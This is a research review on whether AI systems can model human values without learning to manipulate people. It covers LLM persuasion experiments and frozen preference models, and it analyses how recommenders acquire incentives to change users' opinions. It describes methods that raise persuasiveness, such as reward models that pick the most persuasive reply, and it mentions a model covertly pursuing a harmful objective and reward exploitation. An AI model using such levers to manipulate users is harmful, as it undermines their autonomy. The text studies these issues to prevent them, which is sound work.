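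Other tests also gave mixed results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested an automated method on 276 economics field experiments, which study behaviour outside the laboratory. The method predicted 78 percent of outcomes correctly but did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, which recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when a message persuades young people and annoys old ones. A model that misses interactions may predict what works on most people but will be poor at choosing whom to use it on.

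None of this shows whether a model that is better at predicting answers is also better at predicting effects. A model could be better at one and worse at the other. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 60 to 63. One model predicts 65 without the message and 68 with it, so it is off by 5 points each time but gets the 3-point effect right. Another predicts 61 and 62, so it is off by only 1 point each time but predicts an effect of 1 point instead of 3.

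Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, looked for this pattern in a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received one of 11 interventions, such as a message about scientific consensus, or none. Each prompt contained a participant's profile, and three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) predicted what that participant would say about climate change and climate policy, and how much they would do in a task measuring pro-environmental action. Li and Ji compared the results with those of two ordinary regression models, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

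| | Average error about a person | Average error about an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regression models | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

Although the regressions had the advantage of learning from data on real participants, the language models predicted people's responses almost as well. Their errors in predicting effects, however, were about twice as large as the regressions'. Across countries, the two kinds of accuracy correlated at only 0.10, so how well a model described a country's people was almost no guide to whether it could predict what would change their minds. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments with 20,785 participants in total.

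These results may differ from the *Nature* study's partly because the two studies measured accuracy differently. The *Nature* study mainly measured whether predicted effects rise and fall with real ones, whereas Li and Ji measured how far off each prediction was. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect but the average error is more than 2 points. The two studies also used different language models, and stronger ones may have smaller errors.

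For anyone who wants a value model without an influence model, the most useful result is that a prompt can improve predictions of people's responses while worsening predictions of how interventions affect them. Li and Ji selected two prompting strategies using only participants who had received no intervention, as a designer might who wanted to know people's attitudes but not change them. The first strategy, which showed the language model some answers from similar people, gave the most accurate predictions of individual responses in all three models but worsened predictions of effects in eight cases out of nine. Claude's average error in predicting effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The second strategy, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to what they felt obliged to do, had mixed results on individual responses but improved predictions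 of effects in eight cases out of nine.

A prompt can therefore improve a language model's predictions of people's answers while making its predictions of influence worse. But the first prompt removed nothing from the model, which predicted effects better with the second prompt than it had at the start. A poor result with one prompt is thus weak evidence that a language model has no model of influence.

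The models were worse at predicting effects on action than effects on attitudes. When the researchers rewrote three of the interventions to argue for the opposite conclusion, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but its predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern. It seems to have greatly overestimated how much people act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the human participants, compared with 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants and 0.75 when the prompt about values was used. A company that used such a model to design messages might change people's stated attitudes but not their actions.

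Further training on experiments improves some of these predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Training on these responses made language models meaningfully better at simulating studies that weren't in the training data. The responses were recorded under different experimental conditions, so a system can also learn from such data how people respond to influence. Li and Ji's findings are a reason to check separately whether models that simulate responses better also predict effects better.

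### Predicting one person

An assistant that serves Alice has to predict Alice herself, and a model that predicts averages well may not predict individuals well. The most thorough test of individual prediction so far is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which reports 19 preregistered studies. In these studies, a digital twin is a language model whose prompt contains one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic choices. The researchers put new questions to the same people and to their twins, and compared the answers on 164 outcomes.

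They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, with the gap expressed as a share of the answer scale. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of zero would mean that the twins of people who gave high answers were no more likely than other twins to give high answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
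|---|---|---|
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins estimated the average of a whole group about as accurately as a survey of ten people.

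Earlier results looked much better. One study built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they took it again. Peng and colleagues point out that the study's high correlations compared different questions for the same person, which is an easier test. Almost everyone prefers a holiday to having a tooth out, so a model that gave everyone the same two ratings would do well on each person without distinguishing between people.

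The twins had to predict answers. Predicting how a message would change one person's answer is harder still, and the prediction can't be checked directly because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the message. Researchers can instead give information about individuals to a randomly chosen half of the persuaders and see whether those persuaders change more minds.

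### What personal information adds to persuasion

A common fear is that they would change many more. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) writes that "Systems that learn individual preferences gain powerful capabilities for manipulation." On this account, a model that understood a person's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could find the argument that would overcome that person's resistance. Gârbacea supports personalised models, with safeguards, and thinks training everybody's assistant on an average of many people's preferences has its own drawbacks. Gârbacea argues for the claim about manipulation but does not measure the effect.

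The largest measurement comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

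The researchers tried three ways of giving a model information about the person. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into its prompt, trained it on conversations that came with this information and nine facts such as age and party, or used the same information in a reward model that chose among its replies. On average, personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the methods added more than 1 point. Other changes made more difference:

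| Change to the persuader | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model that predicts belief change, with open models | 2.32 |
| The same, with leading companies' models | 0.63 |

The reward model in the last two rows is an influence model. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's belief, given the conversation so far. The persuader then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased how far a small model that could run on a laptop moved people from about 6 points to about 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o. A system can therefore become considerably more persuasive by learning what works on people in general, with little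 gain from learning about the particular person. The reward model helped much less with models that their developers had already trained extensively, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

Much of the persuasion came from the quantity of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Strategies from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

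Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read a message tailored to their survey answers, and others had one of two kinds of conversation with the model. Attitudes moved by about 2.5 to 4 points in all four groups, with no clear advantage for the tailored message. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they can't rule out a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

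Some experiments do find that information about a person helps to persuade them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites evidence that messages matched to people's personalities or values can be more persuasive than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a persuader with an inaccurate model of someone may do better without it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attitudes changed more in conversations where the model asked personal questions or tailored its message. The association with calls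 to action was over four times as strong. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because people who are willing to answer personal questions may also be easier to persuade.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to be persuaded by an AI assistant than by an expert, even without personalisation. Its 407 participants made decisions in a fictional setting where they had no prior opinions. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) offers a reason why knowing the listener might matter so little. In an open conversation, a model can succeed with memorised rhetoric and generic strategies that work on many people, without working out what the listener believes.

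Gârbacea's claim is therefore too strong as a description of what current systems have been shown to do. Language models can change people's opinions by several points in ten minutes, but they can achieve most of this effect without prior information about the person. Adding a model of the person's preferences has so far increased the effect only slightly.

There are reasons to expect personal information to help persuaders more in future. Persuaders that weren't given it could still learn about people during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average, so the experiments measured the value of receiving extra information in advance. That information was also limited compared with what an assistant could gather over months. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that assistants already adapt to their users through features such as ChatGPT's custom instructions and Gemini's personal context.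 The digital twin results suggest that simply having more answers may not help much, but the twins were not learning from how each person responded to them.

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points would result if personal information added 21.5 points for 2 percent of participants and nothing for the rest. The chatbots that Williams and Carroll trained on simulated feedback learned to single out a vulnerable minority of that size. Gârbacea also warns that a system could gradually move someone's preferences in a direction that suits the system's owner, which an experiment consisting of one conversation about a policy can't detect.

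### Taking persuasion out of a model

If most of a language model's persuasive ability is general, designers might try to remove it and keep what the model knows about people's values. None of these studies tries this. Li and Ji's two measurements suggest a test, in which a successful edit should make the model worse at predicting effects but no worse at predicting attitudes. But their prompt that included answers from similar people would have passed this test without removing anything from the model, so a tester would have to try many prompts and also measure whether the edited model could still persuade people.

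The results on political persuasion suggest two further difficulties. Much of the models' persuasiveness came from their ability to produce relevant facts and arguments quickly, and an assistant without that ability would be of little use for explaining anything. The reward model was also separate from the model that wrote the replies, so even a model with no knowledge of persuasion would become more persuasive if a reward model reliably picked the most effective of its 12 attempts.

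Training a model to refuse harmful requests suppresses some uses of its knowledge but does not remove it. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. Bickley explains that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing collection.

Another approach helps users recognise manipulation without changing the model. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics as they appear, highlights the words involved and explains what hidden aim they might serve. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Those who saw the labels shifted their beliefs towards the model's objective 78 percent less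 than those who didn't. They also thought the model less reliable and its advice more biased.

The interface looks for tactics such as flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, so it might offer less protection against a model that persuades with a long series of plausible facts. Some part of the system also still needs knowledge of how people are influenced, because the interface has to recognise manipulation to label it.

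## What incentive does a frozen preference model remove, and what does it leave?

Designers who can't remove a system's knowledge of persuasion can still try to remove its incentive to use it. The simplest proposal is to score the system with a frozen model of the user's preferences. If the score never depends on what the user later wants, the system can't raise it by changing what the user wants. To check whether a design achieves this, researchers need a way to identify which variables the system could affect to raise its score.

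### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Each variable has a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first variable directly affects the second. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities (the quantities the decision-maker tries to maximise) and circles for everything else. An arrow into a square means the decision-maker knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when choosing.

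*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot influence who falls ill. The lecturer has also just read the reviews of a recent paper, which have no connection to the test. Of attendance, illness and the reviews, only attendance gives the lecturer a way to improve the results.

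Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a definition. Let D be the decision, X some other variable and U the total utility. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy, there is an alternative decision d such that

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

The right-hand side is the average utility under the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the average utility when the decision-maker still follows that policy but X takes the value it would have had under d. Both averages are conditional on what the decision-maker knows when choosing.

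Suppose a recommender can show a user political posts, which make the user's opinions more extreme, or other posts, which leave them moderate. These invented numbers are the clicks it can expect:

| | Moderate opinions | Extreme opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 4 | 8 |
| Other posts | 5 | 3 |

A recommender that maximises clicks shows political posts because they get 8 clicks and the other posts get 5. To test whether it has an incentive to influence the user's opinions, we can keep the political posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after seeing the other posts. Clicks then fall from 8 to 4, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

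Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone show where such an incentive is possible. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to a utility:

D → … → X → … → U.

Half of the proof is simple. If no chain leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the decision. If no chain leads from X to U, then changing X does not change the utility. In both cases, the two averages in the definition are equal.

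The other half uses a constructed case in which the incentive exists. Every variable on the chain is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, while every variable off the chain is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility would be 0.

The theorem rules out the incentive when the diagram has no chain, whatever the numbers are. When there is a chain, some numbers produce the incentive, but the real ones may not, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the method requires knowing what causes what. The theorem covers only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the theorem applies to a recommender that shows many posts.

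### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that chooses a series of posts. It has a model of the user's original opinions, and its designers want it to suit the user's interests without manipulating the user. Their first diagram has these arrows:

- The user's original opinions affect both the recommender's model of them and the user's later opinions.
- The recommender consults its model when it chooses the posts.
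- The posts affect the user's later opinions.
- The posts and the later opinions both affect clicks, which are the utility.

The posts a recommender shows can affect the user's later opinions, which can affect clicks. This chain passes the test, so the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that it might, for example, make the user more emotional because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

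The incentive depends on two arrows, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to the score. Carey and colleagues think designers can do little about the first, since people react to what they read, so they remove the second. The recommender is instead rewarded for the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls this a frozen preference model and treats it as one case of a more general method.

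In the table above, the frozen model uses only the column for moderate opinions. Other posts now score 5 and political posts score 4, so the recommender shows other posts. Changing the user's opinions would not affect either score. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to find posts the user would have liked anyway.

One reader of the proposal gave an example with a longer series. A site plans five posts, each linking to the next, and the user leaves if they don't click a link. Users click a link about cats with probability 0.5. They click a first link about pandas with probability only 0.4, but those who do become so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link.

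| Plan | Actual expected clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat links | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda links | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The panda plan earns 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. A frozen model doesn't account for the user's new fondness for pandas, so it predicts only 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66. The frozen recommender therefore chooses cats, while one that maximises actual clicks chooses pandas. The frozen recommender loses more than half of the possible clicks because it ignores any gain that comes from changing the user.

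Alice's assistant would likewise lose its incentive to teach her to like the kitchen's mild soup if its reward came from a frozen model of her original taste for salt. Later mild soups would score no better than the first, so teaching her would not increase the reward. Separately, the frozen model might no longer match what she likes.

### Learning from people who have already been influenced

Freezing a preference model prevents it from changing later, but the data it learned from can already reflect influence. Carey and colleagues warn that the click prediction must not include the effect of opinion change. The prediction probably will include that effect if the training data come from people who saw several posts in a row.

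Suppose the site has already shown the first link in its panda series to 100 people. Forty of them clicked it, then saw four more panda links each and clicked them all. The records contain 260 panda links and 200 clicks, a rate of 77 percent. The cat links have a rate of 50 percent throughout. A model that learns one click rate per topic from these records will rate pandas well above cats, although new users prefer cats.

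Freezing this model preserves the effect of the influence. The model uses a click rate of 77 percent for every link, so it predicts about 2.4 clicks from the panda plan, more than the plan actually gets. The recommender shows pandas, and the user grows fonder of them. Yet the diagram looks the same as before, with no arrow from the user's later opinions to the score.

Carey and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to use a prediction model that treats posts as independent, so that its prediction for one post does not depend on the others. The other is to train the model on people who have each seen only one post. Everitt and colleagues keep the second idea and describe a model that predicts how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own.

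Assuming independence isn't enough in the panda case. The model with one click rate per topic already assumes it but still gives 77 percent, because influenced users produced most of its data. The assumption prevents the model from planning a sequence in which one post prepares the user for the next, but it doesn't remove the average effect of past sequences. In this case, using only the first link each person saw gives the correct 40 percent for pandas.

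If each user has seen a thousand posts, that remedy requires the site to ignore 99.9 percent of its records. The reader who gave the panda example agreed that one-post data would work but expected much worse recommendations. One click also reveals little about a particular person, so a practical model has to combine data from many users, usually by grouping them by similar interests. That makes it hard to distinguish a user's original opinions from those the site has already influenced.

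The remedy also removes the influence of only the site's own earlier posts. A new user may have spent years on another site, and the model will treat whatever that site encouraged them to think as the user's original opinions.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued that a frozen score can fail to prevent manipulation even when the designers freeze the right variable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their own method has this problem. It arises when the frozen variable has mutual information with other variables that affect the score, meaning that knowing one helps predict the others.

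Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses an opponent for each new player and tries to maximise what the player then spends on weapons. It can do this by matching the player with a much better opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The player loses, blames the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to do this, the designers predict spending from the player's ranking of the weapons before the match.

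In one version, the system chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a showy sword that costs more but works equally well. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful in a fight. Only the player's ranking of the weapons differs between the two matches, so the model can learn that the ranking explains the extra spending. When the original ranking is restored, the model predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after either match. The system therefore gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the showy sword, but it also has no reason to avoid that choice.

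Now replace the showy sword with an equally good but expensive mace. Watching an expert use a mace also teaches the player how to fight with one. Every player in the data who has overrated the mace has therefore also learned mace skills, and every player who kept the original ranking has learned sword skills. Let the longsword cost $5 and the mace $20, which are invented prices:

| | Opponent with longsword | Opponent with mace |
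|---|---|---|
| Actual spending | $5 | $20 |
| Prediction with the ranking frozen, if the model attributes spending to the ranking | $5 | $5 |
| Prediction with the ranking frozen, if the model attributes spending to skill | $5 | $20 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Their predictions differ only for a player who has learned mace skills but kept the original ranking, and the data contain no such player. If the model happens to attribute spending to skill, the system will still choose the mace opponent after the ranking is frozen.

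More data would eventually include some of the missing players, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is supposed to be stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on this artist's purchases.

Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. After Armstrong and Gorman's criticism, the researchers agreed that a system might still affect a variable as a side effect, and added the word "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because the system could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The last row of the table supports Armstrong, because the frozen system makes the same choices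 there as one that benefits from misleading the player.

The reader who gave the panda example replied that the diagram left out other ways the opponent affects spending. For example, an opponent who steals all the player's possessions will make the player buy replacements, whatever the player thinks of maces. The reader also replied that designers can freeze the player's skill as well as the ranking. The model would then make the same prediction for both opponents in the table, whichever explanation it had learned.

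Freezing more variables solves the problem in this example, but it requires the designers to find every proxy and makes the system worse at its job. If they froze everything the opponent could affect, the system would have no basis for choosing an opponent, and, as the reader pointed out, it would be simpler to choose one at random. It would be useful for a company to know how much it can freeze before the recommendations are no longer worth having.

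### Including the origin of the model

The panda data and the mace data cause the same problem because, in both cases, people's responses to influence have shaped the scoring rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows how to include this effect in the diagram. Everitt and Farquhar both worked on the paper, so the criticism comes partly from people who developed the method.

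An ordinary diagram shows which variables affect which others, but not what determines the strength and direction of those effects. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism node for each variable, which represents the rule for how that variable responds to its causes. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first rule would change the second.

In their introductory example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. The diagram therefore has an arrow from the rule that places the cheese to the rule by which the mouse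 chooses.

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This adaptation may happen during training. A trained recommender might keep showing the same posts after its users changed, but training it on different users would have produced a different recommender. The definition therefore applies to the training process and the recommender together.

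For the recommender with a frozen model, the result depends on how the designers obtained the model. If they fitted it to past user data, as is common, a change in how people react to posts would have changed the data, and therefore the click predictions and the recommender's policy. The extended diagram has a chain from the rule for opinion change through the scoring rule to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user, even though the ordinary diagram shows no incentive.

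The panda example makes the test concrete. Compare the real users, who become fond of pandas, with imaginary ones whose opinion of pandas never changes:

| Data behind the frozen model | Real users | Users whose opinions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first link each user saw | Shows cats | Shows cats |
| All the links | Shows pandas | Shows cats |

With first-link data, the recommender does the same thing whether or not people can become fond of pandas, but with all the data, it shows pandas only because people can become fond of them. The mobile game also fails the test when its model attributes spending to skill. If players had never overrated the mace, they would have bought the longsword, and the system would not have learned to choose the mace opponent.

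Kenton and colleagues conclude that the ordinary test for incentives is reliable only when the rule for each non-decision variable is independent of the other rules in the system. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a click predictor that met this condition, but the diagram alone can't show whether it does. An auditor checking whether a frozen model is safe therefore needs the history of its training data as well as its design.

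A similar mistake is possible when a system has several parts. In a common training method called actor-critic, one part (the critic) predicts the reward from each possible action, and another (the actor) takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately. If a diagram treats the critic as the only decision-maker, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a chain from the critic's decision to its goal, so the test finds no incentive to affect them. But the two parts together clearly work to increase the reward, and the correct diagram has two decision-makers. A recommender that combines an accurate click predictor with a rule for picking the highest prediction has the same structure, so checking the predictor alone could miss what the combination does.

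### What a system without the incentive may still do

If the diagram is right and the predictions contain no trace of past influence, the frozen design guarantees that the best policy will never give up a predicted click to change somebody's opinions. However, the policy won't give one up to avoid changing them either. If new users clicked the first panda link with probability 0.51 instead of 0.4, the frozen recommender would show pandas for the extra 0.01, regardless of the obsession that followed.

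This recommender would have an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which includes side effects. It would still have no instrumental control incentive, because the change would not increase its reward.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, connect the difference to the ordinary idea of intention. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys somebody else's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that the same test on a diagram identifies both intended outcomes and instrumental control incentives. On this account, the frozen recommender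 doesn't intend to make anyone obsessed with pandas, even if its recommendations have that effect.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a further condition for safety, that people's preferences be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to change them for the worse. They suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable, because people already hear arguments from many sides. But they also describe how stability could fail, for example if the content that most interests someone with a certain outlook would also radicalise them. A recommender that only served the person's original interests would then radicalise them without any incentive to do so. One counterexample is enough to show that preferences are unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that they are stable.

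Their simulation shows a mild version of the problem. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Scoring recommenders by the users' starting preferences slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. Similarly, if a frozen assistant served Alice the salty soup she originally liked, but more often than she used to eat it, she might come to want it even saltier.

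Freezing the preference model also doesn't stop a recommender from exploiting weaknesses that people already have. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose users watch any video that matches their taste for comedy or drama, or that is addictive. It can get the highest possible score either by matching their tastes or by showing everyone addictive videos. A frozen model that correctly learned these habits would predict the same viewing time for both policies, so the score would not favor the helpful one.

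Systems can also behave in ways that their present reward doesn't encourage. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that rewards each step by its immediate result and by an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. Using the same diagram test, the paper shows that the system has no instrumental control incentive on later rewards. It adds that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because other parts of training might give a system a disposition to exploit flaws in its reward over several steps. A chatbot with a frozen reward would similarly keep any persuasive habits it had learned from other training. The incentive can return if the overseer's judgements depend on what happened afterwards, much as data from whole sequences brought the panda effect back.

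A system can also have an incentive that doesn't show in its behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, describes such incentives, which a change in the learning algorithm or the training set-up can reveal. A recommender might therefore pass a behavioural test for manipulation, then begin to manipulate people after an apparently harmless update. Removing the incentive would protect against this.

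Removing an incentive does not undo earlier influence. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can get its user to follow more of its advice by encouraging reliance. Resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build up reliance, but doesn't recover what the user has already lost by following its advice. Similarly, if a company froze its preference model today, the model would record opinions that the company's own recommender had helped to form in long-standing users, and those opinions would determine how every later post was scored.

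## What goes wrong when people change and the model does not?

A frozen model can be wrong about people even if no AI system has ever influenced them. If people change while designers are still collecting data, the model is wrong about their preferences from the start. If they change later, the model is accurate at first, but the system keeps acting on preferences they no longer hold.

### One preference fitted to two

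Suppose Alice chooses salty soup over mild soup 80 percent of the time in January, but 20 percent of the time in March, after two months of low-salt dinners. An assistant that fits one fixed preference to equal numbers of choices from the two months will estimate 50 percent, which is 30 points off for each month.

The assistant will also misjudge how much she cares. If she follows the same exponential choice rule as the simulated recommender users, with β = 1, the difference between her scores for the two soups is

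R(salty) − R(mild) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that she chooses the salty one. The difference is +1.39 in January and −1.39 in March, but the fitted 50 percent gives 0. By this estimate Alice is indifferent, so the assistant may as well order whichever soup is cheaper. More choices from the same two months wouldn't help. With 1,000 of them, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3 points, and it is still 30 points off.

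The assistant's model is misspecified because it assumes that people's preferences stay constant. Wrong assumptions about how people choose cause similar errors. Carroll and colleagues mention that a learning method that assumes people choose well may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose.

An obvious remedy is to discard old data. Suppose Alice's probability of choosing salty soup falls by one point a day, from 80 percent on day 1 to 20 percent on day 61, and the assistant estimates the day 61 figure from her most recent dinners. It then makes two errors, one because the data are out of date and one because there are so few choices:

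| Dinners used | Error from old data | Typical error from chance | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 5 | 3 points | 19 points | 19 points |
| Last 15 | 8 points | 12 points | 14 points |
| Last 30 | 16 points | 9 points | 18 points |
| All 60 | 31 points | 6 points | 31 points |

Using about 15 dinners works best here, though the estimate is still typically 14 points off. If her taste changed more slowly, a longer period would work better. So the designers need some idea of how fast her taste is changing to decide how much data to discard, and a drift model estimates that rate.

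Designers could also use data from other people. Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure that groups people by preference state, learns a separate reward function from each group, and uses records of many people over time to estimate how they move between states. This assumes that people in the same state evaluate things alike and change by the same rules, that the data cover every state and transition, and that somebody can tell which state each person is in. The procedure also estimates how people change after each of the system's actions, so a designer who uses it to correct a value model also gets an influence model.

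### How much small errors matter

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a series of decisions a person makes.

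They prove that when actions come from a continuous range, any set of observed actions could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose preferences the model gets badly wrong. In a simplified version of their example, people pick a number between 0 and 1, and some prefer low numbers while others prefer high ones. If the only observed choice is 0.9, the model infers that the person prefers high numbers. But this person prefers low numbers, apart from a strong attraction to a tiny range around 0.9. The range is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts for someone who prefers low numbers, but the only observation happens to fall inside it.

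Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to have quirks in exactly the places where someone is looking. They also prove that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions.

Here c measures how strongly the condition holds. The condition is roughly that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The paper includes a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, even though it seems natural.

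Their experiments support the hopeful result. In one, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumed near-perfect play gave wrong estimates of where they were trying to land, and the error shrank steadily as the researchers made the assumed behaviour more like the players' own.

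Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, are less optimistic. Their first paper on the problem, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), treated two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they used a finer measure and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

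Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the ordinary distance between reward functions. Suppose Alice's true scores for two soups are 1 and 0. Estimates of 100 and 0 are 99 away from the truth, but they rank the soups correctly. Scores of 0.01 and 0 are only 0.014 away from scores of 0 and 0.01, but the two pairs rank the soups in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank every policy in the same order. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is usually false.

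Neither analysis fully covers Alice's case, because both assume one true reward function behind the data. She has had two, so the size of the error depends on which month's preferences count as the truth. The closest experiment simulated players who were still learning the spacecraft game, but each player stayed at one stage of learning. Predicting 50 percent when the truth is 80 percent is also more than a small error, so we can expect trouble whichever analysis is right about small errors. The hopeful result matters more once the designers have separated the January data from the March data, because a slightly wrong choice rule may then do little damage within each month.

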